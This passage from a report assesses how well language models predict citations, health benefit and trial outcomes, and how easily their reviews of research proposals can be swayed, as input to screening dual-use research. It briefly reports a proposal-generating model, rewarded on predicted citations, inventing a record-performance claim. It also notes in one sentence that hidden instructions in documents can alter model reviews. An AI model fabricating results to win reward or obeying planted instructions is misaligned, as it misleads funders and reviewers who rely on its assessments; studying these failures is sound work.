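The main test used 1,000 pairs in which the citation gap was wider, at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%. As before, the model had to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training. The difference of 11 pairs is too small to show which model is better, but the Qwen3 model is much cheaper to run.

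The trained models might have learned only to recognise famous laboratories or fashionable topics. Tong and colleagues checked this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor, and 245 pairs on very similar topics. In these tests, training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points for the 30-billion-parameter model and a smaller one. On the main test, the gains were 13.0 points for the larger model and 19.2 for the smaller. The difference may mean that the models partly learned to recognise fame and fashion, although the sets of papers also differed in other ways.

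The mix of fields is a serious limitation for a public-health screener. Physics supplied 83% of the training pairs. Biology was grouped with economics, statistics and electrical engineering, and the whole group supplied only 2%. In that group, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 77.4%, its lowest result, while GPT-5.4 scored 78.4%. Models trained only on computer science also improved in other fields, so some of the skill transfers, but this is indirect evidence about research on vaccines or viruses.

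The models also read abstracts, which report results that no proposal can contain, so the 82.7% is best seen as a measure of how well a model judges the importance of finished work.

### When the model already knows the outcome

As with the Swedish fellowship applications from 1994, a model's training data may already contain evidence of the outcome. A famous paper appears there many times because later papers and textbooks discuss it. Even if the model was never given citation counts, it can recognise the title and choose the paper that appeared most often in its training data. This recall can look like a prediction of the paper's success.

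This can inflate an untrained model's score considerably. Suppose a model recognises the more successful paper in 40% of pairs and gets all of those right, but gets only 65% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 79%. On new proposals, which it cannot recognise, its accuracy would fall to 65%. GPT-5.4's 81.6% may be inflated in this way because the main test used papers from the same period as the training pairs, which ended in 2024.

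Tong and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 83.1%. The table shows the scores of this model and others before and after training on citations.

| Model | Main test, before | Main test, after | 2025 papers, before | 2025 papers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
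| Qwen3 4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.2% | 79.9% | 56.1% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 58.7% |

The Qwen3 models did at least as well on the 2025 papers, but the trained Qwen2.5 models lost more than 7 points. One possible reason is that these versions of Qwen3 date from July 2025, while Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. Qwen3's training data may have included some of the 2025 papers, or at least information about which topics were becoming popular. Qwen3 may also be better at generalizing to new papers. Llama 3.1 is older still and did not get worse, but it had learned much less from the training.

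Tong and colleagues report that training still helped when they counted only papers that appeared after a model's release, so remembered papers can't explain the whole improvement. But the comparison suggests that a model's knowledge of its field goes out of date. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy at predicting which AI ideas would work rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect this was partly because the model's training data ended in 2021 and so lacked recent research.

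Luo and colleagues tried to detect memorised abstracts directly. They looked for text that a model predicts easily even though a file-compression program can't shorten it much, which suggests that the model was trained on it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, when the test was applied to models with known training data, scientific articles that were in the data looked much the same as articles that weren't. The method may well miss a paper that appears once in the training data, even though it can detect a speech that appears thousands of times.

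A safer approach is to control the model's training data. Luo and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out the BrainBench abstracts, and it still beat the human experts. This approach could help test estimates of health benefits, which can take decades to appear, because any current model's training data already covers those decades. Researchers could train a model only on text from 2000 or earlier, have it score proposals from that year, and compare its scores with what has happened since. Such a model would have far less text to learn from than today's leading models, so a poor result might not apply to them.

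### Using predicted citations as a reward

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used predicted citations to train a model that proposes research. To build the citation predictor, they had a language model extract the research goal and a description of the idea, but not the results, from each of about 50,000 computer-science papers. These descriptions are closer to a proposal than the abstracts that Tong and colleagues used.

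The researchers divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five classes, from almost none to at least 40 a year. A ten-year-old paper with 100 citations would fall in the third class. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model put 48.0% of the test papers in the right class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. The rank correlation between predicted and true classes was 0.76 for the trained Qwen3 model and 0.40 for GPT-5.

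These are impressive figures for a model that didn't see any results, but the test was easier than it could have been. The classes aren't adjusted for subject, so the model could do well by learning that papers on some topics get more citations than others. The test and training papers also came from the same years, 2010 to 2024, so the model may have benefited from hindsight.

Kale and colleagues then had a second model propose ideas and rewarded it when the first model predicted many citations. To evaluate the proposals, they asked three OpenAI models whether each was impactful compared with the idea in a real paper on the same goal. By majority vote, 51.7% of the trained model's proposals were judged impactful, up from 30.7% before training. Approval rates varied widely between the judges, as GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the trained model's proposals and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. All three rated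 the trained model higher than the original, which is some evidence of improvement, but nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

One of the proposals describes a system for detecting fake faces and includes the claim that it achieves record performance on two benchmarks with much less training data than usual. The claim was invented, since nobody had built the system, but the proposal still counted as impactful. Kale and colleagues say the trained model's ideas are more concrete and detailed. They may be right, but the reward may also have encouraged claims like this one, because a model rewarded for resembling highly cited papers can learn to copy their confident tone as well as their substance.

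### What citations miss

Even perfect predictions of citations would leave out much of what a health agency values. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that citations depend on popularity, the standing of an author's institution and the customs of each field. Tong and colleagues add that some important papers attract little notice for years. The 2025 papers in their test had been out for at most 19 months when they counted the citations, so that test measured early attention rather than lasting influence.

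Citations tend to understate the value of useful null results. A trial may show that a common treatment doesn't work, which spares future patients its side effects and frees money for something better. Once doctors stop using the treatment, researchers may have little reason to cite the trial. Many null results are also never published, so a model trained on published papers could learn to undervalue projects whose main purpose is to rule something out.

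Research can also improve health without producing an influential paper. If the vaccine-storage test from the earlier example succeeded, a health ministry might change its storage rules based on a short technical report. The report would give scientists little to build on and might never be cited. A model that ranked projects by citations, and predicted them correctly, would put this one near the bottom.

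Harmful or alarming work poses the opposite problem: it can be cited often because critics cite what they criticise. Articles that condemn the H5N1 experiments, for example, can add to their citation counts. Online attention also includes criticism. Tong and colleagues' citation-trained model correctly identified which of two papers had attracted more attention online in 86.3% of pairs. It seems to have learned a good deal about what gets noticed, whether or not people approve of it.

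Citation counts also can't be negative, so they can't show that a paper did more harm than good. This may be a minor flaw in ordinary funding decisions, since few projects do serious harm, but it could lead someone screening dual-use research to approve work that should be rejected. For example, a paper that explained how to make a virus more dangerous might get hundreds of citations from alarmed scientists, and a screener who used citations to measure benefit would count them in the paper's favor.

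## Estimating public-health value

A screener has to compare a project's benefit with the deaths and illness its misuse could cause, and predicted citations can't be compared with those harms directly. To estimate the benefit in years of healthy life, the screener has to start with the size of the health problem and work through the steps by which the research result would reach patients.

### From a proposal to years of healthy life

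The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. The burden of a disease in DALYs is the number of years people lose by dying early, plus the number of years they live with the disease multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Dying at 60 instead of 80 adds 20 DALYs, and living for ten years with an illness that has a weight of 0.2 adds 2. The weights are judgements, drawn from surveys in which people compare states of health, but they put disabling and fatal illnesses on the same scale.

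A project's expected health benefit is then a product of five factors:

health benefit = disease burden per year × share the result could prevent × chance that the science works × chance of adoption × years by which the project brings the benefit forward

Suppose a proposed treatment targets a disease that causes 1,000,000 DALYs a year and could prevent 5% of that burden, or 50,000 DALYs a year. The science has a 10% chance of working, which reduces the expected figure to 5,000 a year. If it works, there is a 20% chance that health services will adopt the treatment, which reduces it further to 1,000 a year. The project would bring the treatment forward by two years, so its expected benefit is 2,000 DALYs.

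Statisticians may know the burden fairly well, but the other four factors are mostly guesses. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is less than a factor of 81 (3⁴). Uncertainty on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of factors, which gives a factor of 3 to the power √4, or 9. The benefit could then plausibly be anywhere from about 220 to 18,000 DALYs. Even this wide range is enough to distinguish the project from one worth 20 DALYs.

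If all four errors are in the same direction, the range is far wider, from about 25 to 162,000. This is likely when every factor comes from the same optimistic application. A language model that overstated each factor by 50% would overstate the benefit fivefold.

### Why a few projects carry most of the benefit

The figure of 2,000 DALYs is an average of two very unequal outcomes. The project has a 2% chance of saving 100,000 DALYs, which requires the treatment to both work and be adopted, and otherwise it saves none. Among 50 such projects, an average of one would succeed, and the successes would produce all the benefit.

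Successful projects also differ greatly in value, because their benefits, too, come from multiplying several factors. A treatment that prevents a large share of cases of a common disease and arrives ten years early is worth far more than one that is middling in all three respects. Suppose the benefits of successful projects vary as widely as the estimate above, with nine in ten falling between a ninth and nine times the typical value. If the logarithms of those benefits follow a bell curve, the top tenth of successful projects would account for about half of the total benefit.

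This makes value estimates hard to test. A back-test of 100 projects like the one above would contain two successes on average and would have a 13% chance of containing none. A useless model that predicted no benefit for every project would still be right 98% of the time.

### How often promising research reaches patients

Historical success rates can be used to check the guesses. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed up 101 articles, published in six major basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, 27 of the promised technologies had been tested in a published randomized trial, 19 had a trial with favourable results, and 5 were licensed for clinical use. Only one was in wide use, according to *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*.

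The 2% in the invented example is therefore not especially pessimistic, since it lies between the 5% of findings that were licensed and the 1% that doctors used widely. The rate is probably lower for proposals than for these findings, which had already worked in the laboratory and been published in a leading journal. If a model gave a basic-science proposal a 30% chance of reaching patients, a screener should ask why its chances were so much higher than those of the 101 findings.

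Technologies that had no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. When an article had an author from industry, human testing came about eight times as fast, with a margin of error from 3 to 19. Companies may speed up the work, or they may join the most promising projects. Either way, a model could use the presence of an industry partner to help estimate the chance of adoption.

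Success rates also vary by disease. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* covers 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier.

| Disease group | Therapies | Reached any human study | Reached a randomized trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
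| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

The overall approval rate of 5% is low partly because circulatory diseases make up more than half of the sample. About one in ten of the other therapies won approval. The rates for the small groups are very uncertain. For example, the 20% rate for cancer represents only three of 15 therapies.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The protocol *Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* counts a therapy as translated once it has a positive result in a mid-stage (Phase II) or later trial. Under a similar rule, 19% of the 101 findings would count as successes instead of 5%.

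Good results in animals may not help much in predicting which treatments will succeed. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a review of 1,026 agents that researchers had tested in animals for acute stroke. The agents that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. A language model that gave a proposal credit for strong animal data might therefore be relying on a weak signal.

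Patents can be used to study many more projects, though they are a less direct measure of health benefits. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat) traced 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. Patents directly acknowledged 8.4% of the grants, but private-sector patents cited papers from 31% of them. For patents on marketed drugs, the figures were less than 1% for direct acknowledgment and 5% for citation. Counting only direct acknowledgments would therefore miss most of the grants that contributed to patents.

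Li and colleagues found little difference between basic and applied work. Private-sector patents cited papers from 35% of grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the rest. Links to marketed drugs were about as common in both groups, but kept accumulating for longer among grants not aimed at a disease. A model could therefore be wrong to mark down a proposal for naming no disease, especially if its makers had tested it on only ten years of outcomes.

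A citation in a patent does not show that the drug depended on the grant. Inventors cite papers partly to satisfy legal requirements, and the company might have found the same information elsewhere. The count also misses grants whose papers influenced a patent only through other papers. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues came closer to a counterfactual estimate by using quirks in NIH's funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They estimate that an extra $10 million of funding produces a net gain of 2.3 private-sector patents. This is an average for whole research areas, so it does not show which proposals led to the patents.

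Citations in clinical articles are an earlier sign that research is moving towards patients. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* found that clinical articles had cited the work behind every Nobel prize in medicine from 1995 to 2018 except the one for circadian rhythm. Testing a model against clinical citations should therefore be less unfair to basic research than it sounds. But the prize-winning papers are among the most famous in biology, and this result does not show whether clinical citations separate useful from useless work among ordinary papers.

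### Valuing research by the decisions it improves

An analyst has to guess much less about adoption when a study would inform a choice that health services already face. Value-of-information analysis values research by the better decisions it makes possible. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that a health service with a fixed budget sometimes chooses the wrong treatment because the evidence is uncertain, and patients lose health as a result. The value of new evidence is the health saved by preventing some of these mistakes.

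The usual starting point is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the gain from learning the truth before choosing:

EVPI = E[max B(d, θ)] − max E[B(d, θ)]

Here B is the benefit of decision *d* when the unknown facts are θ, E is the average over the possible values of θ, and max picks the best decision. The first term is the average benefit if the health service learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the benefit of the choice that looks best now.

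Suppose a standard treatment saves 1,000 DALYs a year. A new one at the same price has a 60% chance of saving 1,500 and a 40% chance of saving 400. The new treatment would save an average of 0.6 × 1,500 + 0.4 × 400, or 1,060, so the health service should switch. If the health service knew which treatment was better, it would switch only if the new one was, and would save an average of 0.6 × 1,500 + 0.4 × 1,000, or 1,300. Perfect information is therefore worth 240 DALYs a year. If the choice matters for five years, before something better replaces both treatments, the information is worth 1,200 DALYs.

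This is a ceiling on the value of any real trial. If a trial gives the right result 80% of the time, following its result would save 1,192 DALYs a year on average, 132 more than without the trial. If the trial takes two of the five years, the gain lasts for three years and totals about 400 DALYs, a third of the ceiling. If the new treatment were better in both cases, no result could change the choice, and the trial would be worth nothing however large the disease burden was.

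Analysts often express these values in money. *A lesson in business*, a study of paying employees in Northern Ireland to exercise more, multiplied the EVPI per person by 695,000 employees and one year of benefit. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* considered whether supervising HIV patients in sub-Saharan Africa as they take their medicine is worth the cost. It estimated the population EVPI at about US$492 million. Only two groups of uncertain facts, the cost of supervision and how well it works, had any value when considered separately. Their values (about $1.7 million and $0.9 million) were so much smaller than the total that the figures may be on different scales, but the ranking is still useful. A proposal to measure how quickly the disease progresses would have looked relevant but would not have changed the decision.

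Funders rarely work this way. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) say that experts and other interested parties mostly set research priorities by consensus, a process that can be opaque and open to pressure from special interests. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), for example, tested the alternative in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*. They used a simplified method to estimate the value of nine proposed cancer trials and presented the estimates to the 12-member committee that decides which proposals go forward for funding.

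The method suits clinical trials, surveys and cost studies, which *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* describes as research meant to guide health spending in the near term. It is much less useful for a proposal to determine the structure of a viral protein, because nobody can yet list the treatments that health services would choose between. A screener has to use the longer chain and its rough guesses for such a proposal.

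### Language models and economic calculations

Several studies have tested whether language models can do parts of this work. The language models did best in tests involving the programs that health economists write to compare treatments. These programs follow simulated patients and add up their costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).

In *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling*, Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs to reproduce two published comparisons of cancer drugs, 15 times each. For lung cancer, 14 of the 15 programs had no errors. For kidney cancer, 9 of 15 had none, after the researchers simplified one calculation. The error-free programs came within 1% of the published cost per unit of health gained. But the researchers supplied every assumption and input, using 33 prompts for the lung cancer program alone, so the study tested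 GPT-4's coding and not its judgement. In the later *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development*, a system that was also given its inputs, on a prepared sheet, came within 10% of published results for four programs.

Hirst and Yakob, in *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the published articles instead of step-by-step instructions. Both models reproduced the total QALYs almost exactly. They were less accurate on the extra QALYs that one cancer treatment gives over another. Claude's figures were 98% to 106% of the published ones, and GPT-5.5's were 83% to 104%. GPT-5.5 also underestimated the costs of two pain treatments by 10% and 18% because it misread how long patients took them.

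The extra QALYs are harder to reproduce because they are a small difference between two large numbers. If one treatment gives 5 QALYs and another gives 4.5, a 2% error in the first changes the difference by 20%. Counterfactual benefit is the same kind of difference, so accuracy on totals is weak evidence of accuracy on counterfactual benefit.

Language models are less reliable when they have to find the inputs themselves. In *Exploring LLMs in the Conceptual and Functional Construction of Health Economic Models*, Veljanoska and Szende compared ChatGPT-4's inputs for a study of Alzheimer's tests with those in a published study. ChatGPT-4 put the number of new cases of mild cognitive impairment at about half the published value and some costs at up to twice the published values, but its quality-of-life values were within about 10%. Newer tools seem to be better. In *Benchmarking Generative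 AI Tools for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis (CEA) Model Input Curation* (2026), the three language models' main faults were missing information about uncertainty and unclear citations, rather than wrong values.

If the estimated number of cases is off by a factor of two, the estimated health benefit will be too. That error is serious, but it is small compared with the ninefold uncertainty in the rest of the chain, and a screener can check the number against official statistics. A missing uncertainty range is harder to fix, because the screener needs it to work out how wide the final range should be.

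### Forecasting clinical trials

The chance that a treatment works is harder to estimate, since nobody can look it up. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, tested whether language models could predict the results of randomized drug trials. So that the models could not rely on memorized results, they removed every trial for which an automated search found results posted online before a cutoff date, including in press releases, conference abstracts and financial reports. They then checked 50 trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each, and found only one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

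One of their two test sets has 857 questions about 240 trials and a cutoff of 31 August 2025. Most questions are about whether the treatment did significantly better than the alternative on a particular measure, such as survival after five years. Others are about whether the trial met a stated goal. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative results, so guessing scores 50%. The first two rows are conventional programs the researchers trained on thousands of older trials.

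| Method | Treatment better than the alternative | Trial met its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| Small neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| o3-mini | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 57.9% |

The language models did better than the conventional programs on the first kind of question and worse on the second. On an earlier set of trials, with a cutoff of January 2025, Claude scored 80.2% on the second kind. Wang and colleagues suggest Claude may have seen some of those results in training. But they don't list GPT-5 as having that advantage, and its score fell almost as far, from 77.6% to 58.2%, so the later questions were probably just harder.

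Extra evidence did not always improve the predictions. Reports of about 15 similar completed trials raised some scores and lowered others. In preliminary experiments, animal and observational studies consistently made the predictions worse. This is a bad sign for assessing early-stage proposals, which often have no other evidence behind them.

Suppose a model is right 74% of the time about both treatments that work and treatments that don't. In the invented example, a favourable prediction would raise the chance that the science works from 10% to 24%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 4%. The expected benefit would rise from 2,000 DALYs to about 4,800 or fall to about 750. This change would be useful, but the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate about laboratory proposals as about drug trials, which have a detailed plan and usually years of earlier research behind them.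 Wang and colleagues also had the models choose an answer, whereas the chain needs a probability.

Prediction accuracy also varies with the stage of the trial. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports results for a text-reading program simpler than a large language model. Given one successful and one failed trial, the program scored the successful one higher 66% of the time in Phase 1, 60% in Phase 2 and 66% in Phase 3. It was weakest in Phase 2, where a forecast would be most valuable because that phase is usually the first proper test of whether a drug works in patients.

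### Judging research meant to guide policy

Health benefit also depends on whether research matters to decision-makers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science that bear on global priorities. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro with the same instructions the experts receive, which ask for a score from 0 to 100 on each of seven criteria.

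GPT-5 Pro's ratings of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average. When adjusted to estimate agreement with a single expert, the correlation was 0.44, about the same as the 0.43 between two experts. GPT-5 Pro's scores were on average 6 points higher than the experts' and closer to the middle of the scale.

"Global relevance" is the criterion closest to public benefit. GPT-5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts' average, while the experts' correlation with one another was 0.13. This gap is more likely due to chance than to a near-perfect match between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' underlying consensus, although the figures taken literally would imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the two. With 37 papers, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.4. If experts do agree this little about relevance, their scores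 are a poor check on anyone's estimate of it.

Klotzbücher and colleagues studied finished papers, and some of these papers, or discussions of them, may have been in GPT-5 Pro's training data. They also did not check whether the papers that scored well on relevance later changed any policy.

### Which links have tests

None of these studies compared a model's estimate of a proposal's eventual health benefit with what happened. They cover only some of the steps between a proposal and any health benefit.

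| Link | Closest test of language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease burden | Finding inputs for economic comparisons | One incidence figure wrong by half in 2025; mostly missing uncertainty in 2026 |
| Share preventable | Rebuilding published comparisons of treatments | Accurate with given inputs, less so on differences between treatments |
| Chance that the science works | Predicting results of drug trials | Balanced accuracy of about 58% to 74% on the later two-way questions |
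| Chance of adoption | None; ratings of global relevance are a distant substitute | Correlation of 0.43 with experts, who barely agreed with one another |
| Years brought forward | None | Unknown |

The gaps matter because adoption and timing can change a proposal's public-health value as much as the science can. Researchers could test both. For adoption, they could take treatments that succeeded in trials some years ago and have a model with older training data predict which ones health services would adopt. For timing, they could take discoveries that two groups made independently and check whether the model predicts how far apart they were made.

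### Research for a pandemic that may not come

Estimates for preparedness research need a different first factor, because a disease that has not yet appeared has no recorded burden. A screener can replace the yearly burden with an expected burden, which is the chance that a pandemic comes while the research is still useful, multiplied by the DALYs that pandemic would cause.

Suppose a project would develop a prototype vaccine for a family of viruses. There is a 10% chance that one of the viruses causes a pandemic in the next 20 years, and the pandemic would cause the loss of 100 million DALYs. The prototype has a 25% chance of being ready and effective, in which case it would prevent 2% of that loss by making a vaccine available sooner. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 100,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.02, or 50,000 DALYs. That is 25 times the benefit of the treatment in the earlier example, but the prototype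 has a 97.5% chance of never saving anyone.

Ordinary outcome data provide very little evidence about a project's value when that value depends on the chance of a rare pandemic. Suppose one forecaster puts that chance at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. The first would give 20 years without the pandemic a probability of 98%, and the second would give it 82%. Going 20 years without one would therefore favour the first forecast only slightly, although the project is worth about nine times as much over that period if the second is right.

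A single pandemic determines the value of many projects at once, so collecting more projects doesn't solve the problem. A thousand influenza projects from a decade without an influenza pandemic would all show no pandemic benefit, and together they would count as only one observation. After a pandemic, models can have the opposite bias. One trained on text about COVID-19 would favour old coronavirus proposals in hindsight. Even with a model whose training data ended before 2020, researchers could test the estimates on only one pandemic.

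Some parts of the estimate can be tested sooner. A trial can show whether a prototype vaccine produces an immune response, a factory can measure how long switching production takes, and a surveillance network can show whether it detects ordinary outbreaks earlier than hospitals do. Researchers could score a model's forecasts of these results within a few years. Some preparedness work also has benefits in normal times, such as a better seasonal flu vaccine. A screener can estimate those benefits with the ordinary chain and add them to the total.

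A screener could use one outside estimate of the chance of a pandemic for every project on the same family of viruses. The estimate should not come from the proposals, or from a model that has only read the proposals. If it were ten times too high, the estimated pandemic benefit of each project would be too, but the projects would still rank in the same order on that benefit. The error would still distort any comparison with a malaria project, or with a risk of misuse that doesn't depend on a natural pandemic.

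## Testing whether the estimate can be swayed

Much of a model's information about a project's benefits comes from the applicants, who want it funded. They choose which disease figures to cite, how large an improvement to promise and how confidently to promise it. They have a reason to exaggerate, especially if the benefits must outweigh a hazard. According to *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), a model that scores papers from their abstracts can detect but not verify a claim of originality, so authors might raise their scores by exaggerating.

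To test whether a feature of a proposal sways the estimate, a screener can change only that feature and have the model score both versions repeatedly. If the average scores differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the feature must be responsible. The test can show that a model responds to something irrelevant, such as a famous university's name, or ignores something important, such as the loss of the only partner who would use the results.

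### Six proposals with planted weaknesses

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, applied this method to six real computer-science proposals to EPSRC. They devised 42 alterations, each meant to weaken one aspect of a proposal: its funding, timeline, competency (the team's skills), alignment with the funding call, clarity or impact. For example, they removed key staff or made the schedule unrealistically short. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reviewer and ran it offline to keep the proposals confidential.

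They compared three ways of running the review. In the simplest, the model read the whole proposal and the funder's guidance at once, often more than 30,000 tokens. In the section-by-section review, it assessed the research plan, team, costs and ethics separately. In the "council", the model played five characters, including a cost analyst and an "impact champion", who each wrote a review and ranked the others' reviews before a chair combined them. Three other language models then decided by majority vote whether each review had criticised the planted weakness or an obvious consequence of it. The table shows how often each type of review did so.

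| What the researchers altered | Whole proposal at once | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Competency | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All alterations | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The results for impact claims matter most for a value estimate. The whole-proposal review caught 10 of 236 altered impact claims, the council 7 of 170, and the section-by-section review 71 of 233. Some edits removed the project's long-term or short-term outcomes, or replaced the people who would benefit with irrelevant ones. Others changed the size of the promised benefit. For example, a "significant boost" in the efficiency of translation became a "minor refinement" in one edit and a "fundamental shift" in another. A screener who gave the model a whole proposal at once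 could therefore expect it to miss most such changes.

Reading shorter pieces of text probably helped the model notice more planted weaknesses, but its harshness may also have helped. The section-by-section review gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the other methods on a six-point scale. A harsher reviewer will name more planted weaknesses by chance, and the rates in the table don't subtract criticisms that the model would have made of the original proposal. The alignment results may also overstate the model's ability, because the researchers altered the funding call instead of the proposal for those tests, and the model may have learned from public documents what such calls normally contain.

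A test of one small model on six proposals from one university can't show how well the best current models would do. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, found 96% of the errors planted in medical papers, but those were errors of method, which a trained reader can recognise from the paper alone. A "fundamental shift" may look consistent with the rest of a proposal. Human reviewers did not take Thorne and colleagues' test, so we don't know how many of the altered claims they would have caught.

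### Rewarding the wording

The opposite fault is a score that changes when only the wording changes. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference to see how a model would treat machine-written papers. They took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had a program based on DeepSeek models write a rival to each, using the same keywords. A second DeepSeek-based program played the reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the senior reviewer who weighed up the result. The machine-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human-written one in 26%, with 8% tied. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 as the reviewer.

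Human judges did not share this preference. Li and colleagues gave them the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, and they preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. The simulated reviewers were most likely to have erred on these pairs, so the disagreement would probably be smaller across all 100 pairs.

The main limit of the simulation is that nobody ran the experiments in the machine-written papers. To save time, the program predicted the results and wrote them up. It could report any degree of success, and a reviewer with only the text could not tell that the results were invented. The 66% therefore reflects both a preference for machine-written prose and the effect of invented findings. This is less of a problem for judging proposals, because the benefits in a proposal are also untested predictions.

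Another of the team's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. A model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, which was meant to change the phrasing but keep the content. When it had rewritten 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. Some of the rise could be legitimate if the new text was clearer, or spurious if the model also strengthened a few claims.

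Even a quarter of a point can matter when a model's scores are close together. In the UK funding call described earlier, Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.25 on a six-point scale. If rewording raised an average application's score by 0.1, the application would overtake about 16% of its rivals.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, looked for stylistic features that might sway ChatGPT's scores, using 99,277 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. In many subjects, the length and complexity of an abstract's language were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' scores. The expert scores were for departments rather than single articles, which would weaken their association with any one abstract and may explain part of the difference.

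Li and colleagues also found that human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts used more words about subjects such as bias, risk and limitations. Machine-written papers on these subjects, which kept a positive tone, scored higher. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying for public health, where a valuable project may aim to show that a common treatment fails or does harm.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* that instructions hidden in a document can also alter a model's review.

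### Names, countries and fields

An author's name and employer are easy to change without changing the research. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) had nine models rate 252 ICLR submissions, changing one fact about the author at a time. In comparisons between a highly ranked university and a low-ranked one, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating about 78% of the time, favoured the highly ranked university about 15% of the time, and favoured the low-ranked one 6% or 7% of the time. All nine models favoured the highly ranked university more often than the low-ranked one. Most also gave higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and all nine favoured authors with a hundred papers at leading venues over those with none. The effects of gender were smaller and differed between models.

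Whole-number ratings hid much of the preference. For seven of the models, the researchers also calculated an average rating, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number. Among accepted papers, the small model Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in about 4% of comparisons with whole-number ratings and 69% with weighted averages. Thelwall and colleagues averaged many runs to reveal small differences in quality between proposals, and this method would also reveal small prejudices.

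The low-ranked group included the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and the University of Lagos in Nigeria, so these results don't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of country. One Gemini review treated the Lagos affiliation as a sign of possible "resource constraints". Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, held country constant by pairing Harvard and Stanford with less prestigious universities in the same states. They collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten published papers. When the model acted as a journal editor, a less prestigious affiliation lowered its quality scores by 1.0% on average, and the penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. When it acted as a reviewer, a less prestigious affiliation raised its rate of recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. These effects are small, but the papers were good enough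 for a leading journal, and the effects may be larger for borderline work.

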